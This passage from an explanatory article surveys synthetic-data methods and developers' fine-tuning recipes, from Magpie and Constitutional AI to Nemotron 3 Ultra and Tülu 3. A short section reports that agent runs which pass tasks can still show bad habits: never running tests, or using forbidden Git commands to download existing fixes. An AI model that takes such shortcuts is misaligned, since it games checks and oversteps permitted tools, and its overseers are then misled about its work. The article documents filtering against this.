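| Magpie, using Llama 3 70B Instruct, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 |
| Meta's own training for Llama 3 8B Instruct | Over 10 million, plus preference training | 22.9 |

The same 8B model wrote the data in the first two rows, so the difference comes from the method or the amount of data. The method is probably the main reason, since Self-Instruct's gains from more data flattened out early. These two rows don't show how Magpie's instructions compare with those of real users.

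The students were much weaker at maths. The one in the third row scored 47.9% on GSM8K, against 71.7% for Meta's model. Over half of the generated instructions were requests for information and few required reasoning, so the students were trained on few examples of it. A developer can correct this with a system prompt, a message placed before the conversation. Describing the generating model there as a maths assistant makes it more likely to produce maths questions. Adding 150,000 demonstrations on maths, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%.

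Magpie only works with a model whose chat template the developer controls, which usually means one with downloadable parameters. In longer conversations, the 8B model also sometimes failed to stay in the role of the user.

### Planning before writing

In Self-Instruct, the model writes a new instruction straight after reading existing ones. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) has the model first write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). The prompt shows the model two existing instructions and asks it to list what they have in common, use the list to plan a new instruction, and then write it. Given a request for a story about a lighthouse and another for a poem about a shipwreck, the model might list the sea, danger and creative writing, and plan a request for a ship's log from the night of a storm.

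Mixing examples from different subjects can produce strange results, such as a cross between a story and a programming task. Yu and colleagues therefore sorted the existing instructions into eight categories and always drew both examples from the same category.

For maths and other tasks with a definite answer, the model writes the question and its answer together. Yu and colleagues then have a model attempt the question several times without seeing the earlier reasoning. They keep the question only if the most common answer matches the original one, because otherwise the original answer is probably wrong or the question too hard.

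They report better results on both reasoning and general requests than with ordinary Self-Instruct data or human-written instructions. But they trained their models with reinforcement learning and preference training, where the student writes its own responses. The results are evidence that planning produces better instructions, which would probably also help in SFT, though the experiments didn't test that.

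### Turning documents into demonstrations

All these methods have a model write the response. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead took passages that people had written on the web, had a model write an instruction that each passage could be a response to, and then had the model select the best pairs. By the definition used here, these are human-written demonstrations with model-written instructions, the combination missing from Ma and colleagues' list of datasets. This method avoids the cost of paying writers for responses, because the responses already exist.

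But a passage from the web rarely reads like an answer to someone's question. Working on a much larger scale, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) address this in *FineInstructions* by starting from questions people actually ask. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing datasets. After filtering, they used a small model to turn about 18 million of these into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions of what should go there.

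If someone asked how long to roast a two-kilogram chicken, the template might replace the chicken with "a certain weight of a certain meat". A search program compares each document with descriptions of the documents that suit each template, and might match this template with a web page about Christmas goose. A second small model then fills in the goose and its weight, and answers the question with an excerpt from the page.

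At least 80% of each answer has to come from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last few words of each long excerpt, with a mark for the gap, and a program fills in the rest. A judge model then scores each pair from 1 to 5, and those that score at least 4 go into the dataset, which has over a billion pairs.

Patel and colleagues call the result "primarily human-written", which is a fair description of the words, although nobody wrote them to answer those questions. They used the data for pretraining, not for SFT on a finished base model. The resulting models gave better free-form responses than models pretrained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. This is partly expected, since they were trained to answer questions throughout pretraining, while the other models were trained to continue web pages.

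### Critique and revision

The simplest way to get responses is to send each instruction to a teacher model and use its output, as Alpaca, WizardLM and Magpie did. The student then learns the teacher's default behaviour. A developer who wants different behaviour has to change the responses or the teacher's input.

Anthropic took the first approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would comply with most harmful requests, and a list of 16 principles written by people. The supervised stage of their method worked as follows:

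1. The model responds to a harmful request.
2. It receives one of the principles, chosen at random, and criticises its own response on that basis.
3. It rewrites the response to fix the problems it found.
4. The second and third steps repeat with other principles.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model first recommends an app for doing so. It then generates a critique of its answer, stating that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised response advises against it.

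Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and the revised responses, leaving out the first attempts and the critiques. They mixed in ordinary helpful responses to keep the fine-tuned model useful. Each round of revision made the responses less harmful, as scored by a model trained on people's preferences. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they revised without writing one first. The principle and the revision step therefore seem to matter more than the quality of the critique.

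### Answering with a specification in view

The second approach is to show the teacher a document describing the desired behaviour, and remove it before training. Askell, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, called this context distillation in 2021. The document could be a set of rules or some sample conversations. If it is C and the instruction is x, the teacher's response y comes from the distribution p(y | C, x), but the student trains on x and y alone. As with human writers, the loss is lowest when the student's distribution matches its source:

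$$p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid C, x)$$

The ideal student therefore gives the same responses without the document as the teacher gives with it, which avoids processing a long document for every request. In practice, the student learns a rule only to the extent that the rule affects the teacher's responses to the training instructions.

For Llama 2, Meta added a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting safer responses without that sentence in the prompt. Some of these responses were vaguer than the model's original ones, so Meta kept a new response only if its safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

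OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, applies the idea to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI gives the teacher its written safety policy for the type of request, and the teacher refers to it while reasoning. A judge model, also given the policy, selects the good responses. OpenAI then trains the student on the reasoning and the answer without showing it the policy, so the student learns to recall the relevant rules and apply them to the case. Reinforcement learning follows this stage.

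Leaving the reasoning in is an important difference from Constitutional AI, where the student is trained only on the final response and has to infer the principle behind it. It also means the training text refers to a document that is no longer there. A phrase like "according to the policy above" would be a mistake worth filtering out of a response to a user, but the student learns what the policy contains from such references in the reasoning.

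Anthropic has since extended its own method. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution, a long human-written description of the character and values Anthropic wants it to have, to generate several kinds of synthetic data for training future versions of Claude. These include material that helps the model learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings suit preference training better than SFT, but the other kinds could all serve as text to imitate.

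### Subtracting the base model

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to separate a teacher's way of following instructions from its knowledge, which the student may not share. Their method, CoDIT, compares a chat model with the base model it came from. Both have the knowledge from pretraining, so the differences between them should come mostly from later training.

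For an instruction x and the response tokens so far, each possible next token v gets a score:

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The program picks the token with the highest score, adds it to the response and repeats. The score measures how much more probable later training made the token, so a token that is very unlikely under the chat model can score highest if it was even less likely under the base model. To prevent this, CoDIT considers only tokens whose probability under the chat model is at least α times that of the most probable token, where α is between 0 and 1.

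Here is how this could work for the first token of a response about the Louvre, with invented probabilities and α set to 0.1:

| Token | Chat model | Base model | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | Yes |
| "Paris" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| "What" | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | No |
| "Bonjour" | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 5.30 | No |

The chat model would normally begin with "The", but CoDIT picks "Paris" because later training tripled its probability. Without the limit, CoDIT would have picked "Bonjour".

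The limit also keeps CoDIT from removing all knowledge. If the response begins "The Louvre is in" and the chat model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.098, so "Paris" stays however high a probability the base model gives it. The subtraction can change the response only where more than one token reaches the threshold.

Ichinose and colleagues had three teachers respond to 250,333 instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and trained three students on each teacher's responses. They compared CoDIT with ordinary responses from the same teachers, and with the best of five ordinary responses chosen by an LLM judge. The table shows scores averaged over the nine teacher-student pairs. WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 are sets of requests from real users.

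| Benchmark | Ordinary response | Best of five | CoDIT | Pairs where CoDIT was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench score | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 8 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 | 9 of 9 |
| The same, corrected for length (%) | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 8 of 9 |
| MT-Bench (out of 100) | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 4 of 9 |

The gains are moderate but consistent on the two larger benchmarks. MT-Bench has only 80 items, so its results are noisier. Nearly a quarter of AlpacaEval's prompts also appear in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but this overlap can't explain CoDIT's lead in the table, since all three methods used the same instructions.

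It is less clear why the method works. An LLM judge gave CoDIT's responses about the same scores as ordinary ones, so the students did not improve because the responses looked better. Ichinose and colleagues offer an explanation based on the "chat vector", the difference Δθ between the chat model's parameters and the base model's. If this difference is small, the score is approximately

$$s(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top} \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

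A token scores highly if making it more probable would move the base model's parameters in the same direction as the teacher's later training did. Training a model on text made of high-scoring tokens should therefore move its parameters in that direction too.

They checked this by fine-tuning the teachers' base models on each kind of response and comparing the resulting changes with the real chat vector. For Olmo 3 7B, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.149 with CoDIT and 0.132 with ordinary responses. CoDIT's similarity was higher, as predicted, but both values are low, so training on either dataset doesn't reproduce most of the changes from the teacher's later training.

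All the benchmarks in the table depend on LLM judges, and none measures how often a student makes things up. CoDIT's responses are better training data by the judges' standards, but it is unclear whether they make students less likely to guess. The method also needs both versions of the teacher, so it can't be used with closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose developers don't release the base model.

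## Filtering generated responses, and what developers' recipes contain

Teacher models make mistakes, and SFT trains the student to copy them. Nearly half of the Self-Instruct demonstrations that a researcher checked contained mistakes by GPT-3, the teacher. Generating responses is cheap, so a developer can produce far more than it needs and discard most of them. This works only if the developer can tell good responses from bad ones, which is much easier when the response is a sorting function than when it is a poem.

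### Running code and matching answers

Developers can filter generated code by running it against tests. A sorting function that returns the right output for every test list stays in the dataset. It may still fail on an empty list, take an hour on a long one or be hard to read. If a model also wrote the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code.

Tests are a weaker guide when the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many turns. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, warns that runs that complete the task can still teach bad habits. For runs that fix real software bugs, NVIDIA's filter looks for several warning signs:

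- The model edited the code but never ran any tests.
- It kept alternating between edits and tests without getting anywhere.
- It left debugging statements in the final code.
- It used forbidden Git commands, such as those that download code from elsewhere.

The last rule is probably there because the real fix for an old bug is often already online.

For maths, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, but this doesn't check the reasoning. A model asked for the area of a 3 by 6 rectangle will get the correct answer, 18, even if it adds up the four sides. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) checked the reasoning in 50 solutions with correct final answers from each of two teacher models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, flawed reasoning was 7 percentage points more common in the smaller teacher's solutions.

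Answer keys can be wrong too. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) found errors in 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding in MT-Bench. A filter using such a key would discard correct responses and keep wrong ones.

Explicit constraints, such as a number of paragraphs, are the easiest to test, but as with IFEval, a useless response can still pass.

### Scoring open-ended responses

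Most requests have no known correct answer to check a response against, so developers usually use an LLM judge or a reward model instead. Nemotron-4's reward model rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, then combines the five ratings into one score.

NVIDIA first used an LLM judge and later switched to this reward model. On pairs of chat responses that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87% of the time and the LLM judge 54%, where guessing would get 50%. This doesn't show that reward models are always better, since GPT-4o scored 70% on the same test.

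Maths problems give some idea of how much an LLM judge misses, because researchers can filter solutions without the answer key and then check them against it. Bansal and colleagues found that over 65% of the solutions from two Gemma 2 models were wrong. After the judge removed those it considered incorrect, about 25% of the rest were still wrong. For two stronger Gemini models, filtering reduced the share of wrong solutions from 40–48% to 23%.

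Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for advice about a difficult colleague. A judge may accept a confidently stated factual error or score responses higher when their style resembles its own, and the developer has no answer key to check its judgments against.

### Duplicates and test questions

Repeated demonstrations give one task extra weight in the loss. Developers remove many of them by looking for sequences of words they share. Like the ROUGE-L filter in Self-Instruct, this method misses repeats of a task that are worded differently.

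Overlap with benchmarks is a more serious problem, because it makes a model look better than it is. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) searched for runs of eight tokens that a training instruction shared with a test question. They counted a match if such runs covered more than half of the test question, and treated a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. They removed either the whole dataset or the matching items. One maths collection, NuminaMath-TIR, lost 11.3% of its contents.

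They also tried comparing texts by meaning, but couldn't reliably tell a reworded test question from an ordinary question on the same subject, so paraphrased test questions could remain in the data. The average benchmark score fell slightly when they removed overlaps from the Tülu 3 data, as one would expect if contamination had inflated some earlier results.

### The arithmetic of rejection sampling

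In rejection sampling, a developer generates several responses to each instruction and keeps those that pass a check or score best. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n responses passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a pass rate of 30% and eight samples, this is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. On average, 2.4 of the eight pass.

If each response costs c to generate and check, and a fraction p of responses pass, each accepted response costs c/p on average. At one cent per response, that is 3.3 cents with a 30% pass rate and 33 cents with a 3% pass rate. This assumes that the developer keeps every response that passes. If the developer always generates eight responses per prompt and keeps at most one, each kept response costs about 8.5 cents at the 30% pass rate. Stopping at the first pass brings this back to 3.3 cents.

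The 94% figure also holds only if every problem has the same pass rate. If the teacher instead passes 60% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, the average is still 30%, but no number of samples will cover more than half the problems. Rejection sampling therefore tends to fill a dataset with problems the teacher already solves well. Responses to the remaining problems have to come from a better teacher or a person.

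Errors in the check also matter more on hard problems. Suppose a check accepts every correct response and 10% of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 30% of the time, the check accepts 30 correct and 7 wrong responses out of every 100, so 19% of the accepted responses are wrong. If the teacher is right only 5% of the time, the check accepts 5 correct and an average of 9.5 wrong responses, so about two-thirds of the accepted responses are wrong.

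Developers can also choose which problems to generate responses for. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family, the developers trained an auxiliary model, tested it on problems with checkable answers, and used the results to decide which problems should get verified reasoning in the final dataset of about 3.7 million examples.

### Why the top score can mislead

When there is no pass or fail, a developer often keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. The highest score goes to a response that is good, or that the scorer overrates, or both. Write the score as s = q + e, where q is the response's real quality and e is the scorer's error. If these are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the expected quality of the top-scoring response, relative to the average response, is

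$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{top}}] = m_n \,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Here m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.42 for eight. If quality and error vary equally, the highest-scoring response is one standard deviation better than average in quality, and its score is too high by the same amount, so half of its lead in score is error. If the eight responses are nearly equal in quality, almost all of the lead is error.

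Random scoring errors would mostly waste effort, but scorers make systematic errors. A scorer that overrates long responses will tend to pick a long one for every instruction, and the student will learn to write at length. NVIDIA chose a reward model with separate ratings partly because such models are better at distinguishing helpfulness from length. It used the scores only to discard synthetic dialogues below a threshold, which puts less weight on small differences between good responses.

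### Many cheap responses or one expensive one

Cheaper teacher models make more mistakes, but the same money buys more of their responses. Bansal and colleagues compared two Google models at August 2024 prices. Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weaker model, cost $0.30. One solution from Pro therefore cost as much as 35 from Flash.

They used Flash and Pro to generate solutions to the MATH training problems, kept those with correct final answers, and fine-tuned three student models on them. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once with 35 attempts each, while Pro solved 61% with one attempt each. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy from fine-tuning on Flash's solutions rather than Pro's. In the last column, Flash had five attempts per problem, and its data cost a seventh as much as Pro's.

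| Student | 35 from Flash against 1 from Pro | 5 from Flash against 1 from Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.9% | 5.7% |

The benefit came from having more correct solutions to each problem, and also from solving more problems. In a separate experiment with Gemma 2 9B as the teacher, students trained on just one correct solution per problem did worse than students trained on all of them. The accepted solutions from weaker teachers contained more faulty reasoning, but a judge found no more of it in the students' solutions.

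The advantage depends on the larger number of samples. With one solution per problem from each teacher, the stronger Gemma 2 teacher produced better students. The advantage also depends on discarding wrong answers. Without an answer key, the stronger Gemma 2 model produced slightly better data for the same compute, although Flash's data still beat Pro's. Without filtering, two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

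Bansal and colleagues also had both Gemini models answer 5,000 instructions from OpenAssistant Conversations, again with 35 responses from Flash for each one from Pro. On IFEval, the 9B student scored 12.8% higher (relative) after training on Flash's responses than after training on Pro's. IFEval measures only checkable constraints, so the gain doesn't show that Flash gave better advice or wrote better stories. The Pro dataset was also very small, and with the same number of training steps, the student would have seen each Pro response about 35 times as often. The result is good evidence for buying more responses when the alternative is one response to each of 5,000 instructions, but weaker evidence for a developer who already has a million.

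### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Rejection sampling was central to two influential recipes. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per instruction from its best current chat model and used a reward model to select one. It repeated this over several rounds, so each model generated some of the demonstrations used to train the next. Meta found that training its largest model on code that model had generated didn't help, and could even hurt performance, until Meta started running the programs and using the results to correct or discard them.

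DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, was trained on about 800,000 demonstrations in its larger round of SFT. Roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek generated several solutions to each problem with a version of the model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read, since checking the final answer would not catch these faults. The other 200,000 or so demonstrations covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came from the data and methods used for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

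### Nemotron-4 340B and its 20,000 human examples

NVIDIA reported that over 98% of the data for Nemotron-4 340B's SFT and preference training was synthetic. Most of the instructions were synthetic too. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, generated topics and subtopics, then questions and writing tasks about them. NVIDIA added real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which seemed harder, since Mixtral's answers to them received lower helpfulness scores.

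A model wrote both sides of each three-turn dialogue, user and assistant, from a prompt that gave the user a personality. NVIDIA removed polite phrases from the user's side to make it sound more like real requests, then filtered the dialogues with the reward model.

NVIDIA split SFT into two stages because it found that learning all tasks at once caused conflicts, especially in coding. The first stage used about 800,000 synthetic coding examples, which an LLM had judged for correctness. The second used 200,000 examples of many kinds of tasks, including a little code to limit forgetting. The model's score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, rose from 57.3 to 70.7 in the first stage and fell to 66.5 in the second.

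People supplied about 20,000 examples. Half were for SFT, and the other half were ratings of responses, which NVIDIA used to train the reward model and for preference training. NVIDIA used the reward model to choose which synthetic dialogues to keep and to rank many of the responses for preference training, so about 10,000 ratings helped select hundreds of thousands of examples.

NVIDIA first used Mixtral as the teacher, training an early version of Nemotron-4 on its responses. That model outperformed Mixtral and replaced it as the teacher for the next version. NVIDIA concluded that a student can outperform its teacher, but the student also had a stronger base model, so the demonstrations can't account for all of its advantage over Mixtral.

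### What went into Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3's SFT dataset from 939,344 instructions. Lambert and colleagues generally kept responses written by people or leading models, and had GPT-4o write new ones where responses were missing or came from weaker models.

| Part of the dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Who wrote the responses | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New persona data for maths, code and explicit constraints | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code | 284,919 |
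| Existing maths and code collections | People and models | Mostly models | 221,588 |
| Safety and refusals | People and models | Models, including GPT-4o | 110,983 |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | GPT-4 | 100,000 |
| Aya | Fluent speakers of many languages | The same speakers, some editing existing text | 100,000 |
| FLAN v2 | Templates applied to benchmarks | Mostly existing benchmark answers | 89,982 |
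| OpenAssistant and No Robots | People | People | 16,632 |

The other 15,240 demonstrations were about scientific papers and tables, except for 24 that the researchers wrote by hand and repeated ten times each. Human-written demonstrations therefore made up at most about an eighth of the total, and less than 2% excluding Aya.

To find out what each part contributed, Lambert and colleagues removed one at a time and fine-tuned an 8B model on the rest.

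| Removed | Average of 12 benchmarks | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | |
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | GSM8K fell from 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | Safety fell from 93.1 to 74.7 |

Each part of the data mostly improved the skill it was meant for. These differences are probably real, because five training runs on the full data with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. However, the IFEval gain is less impressive than it looks, because the persona data used the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval.

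None of these experiments tested removing the human-written demonstrations, so we can't tell from them whether the demonstrations were worth including. The WildChat result does show that real users' requests are valuable, even when a model writes the responses.

### Getting more from less data

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, tried to improve on Tülu 3's SFT dataset by filtering it together with SmolTalk, a mostly multi-turn dataset of about 1.04 million examples. They had Llama 3.3 70B label each example's task type and rate the quality of its instruction and response.

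They started with samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept only those with excellent instructions and highly rated responses, which left about 80,000. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on them scored 48.8% on HumanEval, compared with 50.6% for the Tülu sample and 52.4% for the SmolTalk sample. It also scored lower than either on IFEval.

The strict filter had changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information fell to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the thresholds to bring back about 3,000 examples from underrepresented categories, which raised the HumanEval score to 51.2% and the GSM8K score from 66.6% to 69.5%. The IFEval score did not recover for this model, though it improved for a smaller one.

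Applying this method to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. It contains about 40% of the examples in Tülu and SmolTalk combined, and is 14% smaller than Tülu alone. The 8B model averaged 51.6 over 14 benchmarks with TuluTalk, 51.4 with SmolTalk and 50.3 with Tülu, though Tülu remained better for code. The small lead over SmolTalk could be luck in a single comparison, but TuluTalk also had the best average for the four other models tested.

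*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for maths and web research, similarly reports that discarding about half of the candidate demonstrations gave better overall results than training on all of them, though not on every benchmark. Developers can't determine from a single quality score how much code or conversation a dataset needs.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and its teachers

NVIDIA published the weights, training recipe and much of the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It is one of the strongest models of 2026 to be documented this fully, and in NVIDIA's own tests it performed roughly as well as leading Chinese open models of that spring. The main SFT stage used about 60 billion tokens, roughly 80,000 times as many as in LIMA's demonstrations.

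NVIDIA chose different teachers for different kinds of work:

| Domain | Source of the tasks | Teacher | Selection or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Opening requests from real users | GLM-5 | Best of several responses, by a reward model |
| Competitive programming | Programming contest sites | GPT-OSS-120B | Rejection sampling, leaving 3.5 million examples |
| Maths, apart from proofs | Existing problem collections | DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 3.7 million examples |
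| Software bugs | Public collections of GitHub issues | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder | The filter for bad habits described above |
| Using a computer's command line | Adapted and model-written tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 370,000 conversations |

Models wrote all the responses in the table. People contributed contest problems, bug reports and the opening messages of conversations. NVIDIA also wrote strategies for a simulated user, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. It paid data vendors to prepare research questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer.

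In some of the chat conversations, NVIDIA deliberately left weaker responses in the earlier turns and trained the model only on the final response. This trained the model to recover from poor answers without training it to write them.

NVIDIA translated 45,000 English safety examples into six languages, then back into English. It dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10–15% per language, and spot-checked the rest by hand. A translation mistake that the back-translation happens to undo would pass this filter.

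Outsiders can follow the SFT stage fairly closely, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* warns that its public code doesn't fully replicate the later reinforcement learning. The finished model's scores therefore don't show what this SFT data could achieve alone. Other developers are already reusing NVIDIA's data. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes an SFT dataset built mainly from the Nemotron collections.

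### Which teachers a developer may use

All the teachers in the Nemotron 3 Ultra table have downloadable weights, although stronger closed models existed. Licensing is a likely reason, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. The meaning of "competing" is debatable, and many research projects, including Tülu 3, have trained models on output from GPT-4 or Claude.

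Licences for open models vary in whether they allow developers to train other models on the output. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this, but required developers who distributed the resulting model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has few conditions, and explicitly permitted distillation. NVIDIA chose Mixtral as Nemotron-4's first teacher partly because Mixtral's licence was permissive, and NVIDIA's licence for Nemotron-4 allows others to use that model's output.

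The instructions and source documents need clearance too. NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 of the over 97,000 research sessions in OpenResearcher, a public collection, after removing those whose sources weren't cleared for commercial use. Lambert and colleagues rejected ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, because those users hadn't agreed to let anyone train on them. They also avoided NVIDIA's human ratings for Nemotron-4 because some of the prompts came from ShareGPT.

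The best-known dispute began in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, saying that its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained text from those models. Both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders can't tell from a model's style whether its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's output, because text from ChatGPT is widespread on the web.

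In February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms. Anthropic argued that this let competitors copy expensive capabilities cheaply, and that the copies might lack Claude's safeguards. Critics replied that distillation is common and that AI companies had themselves trained on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

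The two complaints aren't quite the same, since using fake accounts to get round a ban is different from learning from public text. But the critics have a point, because it is hard to defend training a model on a novelist's work without asking while forbidding rivals to train on the model's output.

A teacher model's permissive licence doesn't show where its training data came from. MiniMax and DeepSeek models generated some of Nemotron 3 Ultra's demonstrations. If Anthropic is right, some of those responses may have been influenced by Claude, even though NVIDIA used models that anyone can download. Motif 3's developers, who reused NVIDIA's data, would be one step further removed from Claude.

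## Experiments that compare human and synthetic data

The recipes for Tülu 3 and Nemotron show that developers have mostly switched to synthetic responses, but they could have done so just to save money. To find out which kind of demonstration produces a better model, a researcher could give the same instructions to people and to a model, fine-tune the same base model on each set of responses, and ask other people to compare the two resulting models' answers. The main comparisons all depart from this design. Some change the instructions as well as the responses, and others use "human" data in which people only chose between model responses.

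### Adding synthetic data to a human mix

In an early comparison, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base models on two mixes of public datasets. The human mix combined Dolly, OpenAssistant Conversations, FLAN v2 and CoT (benchmark questions with human-written reasoning). The second mix added three datasets with model-written responses: ShareGPT, a coding version of Alpaca, and Alpaca's instructions with new responses from GPT-4. The models trained on the second mix were the first to be named Tülu, and the same group later built Tülu 3.

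| Benchmark | 13B, human mix | 13B, human and synthetic | 65B, human mix | 65B, human and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.2 | 49.3 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 38.5 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.6 | 43.3 | 54.8 | 54.4 |
| TyDi QA (multilingual) | 47.0 | 45.6 | 58.3 | 56.6 |
| HumanEval (code, ten attempts) | 25.0 | 35.9 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 35.0 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 61.8 |
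| Average | 39.2 | 45.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 |

The synthetic data raised the average at both sizes, but most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge. At 65B, the synthetic data improved coding and greatly improved the AlpacaEval score, but the human mix was slightly ahead on the other four benchmarks. Without AlpacaEval, the two 65B averages are 55.6 and 55.7.

This experiment tested adding synthetic data to human data, not replacing human data with it. The second mix was also nearly twice as large, with about 490,000 examples against 250,000. The first mix was "human" only in a loose sense, because 80% of it came from FLAN v2 and CoT, whose responses are mostly answers to benchmark questions and average 31 and 53 tokens respectively.

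Wang and colleagues also trained a separate 13B model on each dataset. On AlpacaEval, the volunteers' responses in OpenAssistant Conversations produced a win rate of 58.1%, higher than the full Tülu mix's, while the human-written responses in Dolly produced 13.7%. Win rates for the synthetic datasets ranged from 5.0% for Self-Instruct to 70.5% for ShareGPT. Keeping Alpaca's instructions but replacing its responses with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%. The specific dataset would therefore predict a model's score far better than whether people or models had written the responses.

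Given prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the 13B model trained on the human mix produced it 76.9% of the time and Tülu 0.1%, probably because Tülu had learned to refuse from OpenAI's models. But the model trained only on OpenAssistant Conversations, which people wrote, was also fairly safe, at 5.2%.

In *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) reports that eighteen researchers and students compared some of the models on 332 instructions. They preferred the 65B Tülu model to the 65B human-mix model in 50.0% of comparisons and the human-mix model in 20.1%, with ties in the rest. They therefore agreed with GPT-4 that the Tülu model was better. The gap was smaller when they judged each response on its own, finding 79.8% of the Tülu model's responses acceptable and 72.3% of the human-mix model's. Many of the human-mix model's responses were evidently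 adequate but less appealing.

### Human and model-written instructions

Ma and colleagues asked more narrowly whether it matters who writes the instructions when a model writes all the responses. They compared their dataset, whose instructions came from visitors to a chat website, with Magpie, in which a model wrote both the instructions and the responses. In two of the comparisons, the datasets had the same teacher and number of demonstrations. The student was the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and GPT-4 scored its responses on MT-Bench.

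| Teacher | Demonstrations in each dataset | Model-written instructions | Human-written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

These gains are too large to be explained by random variation in sampling, since scores varied by only about 0.1 when the same model answered the questions again.

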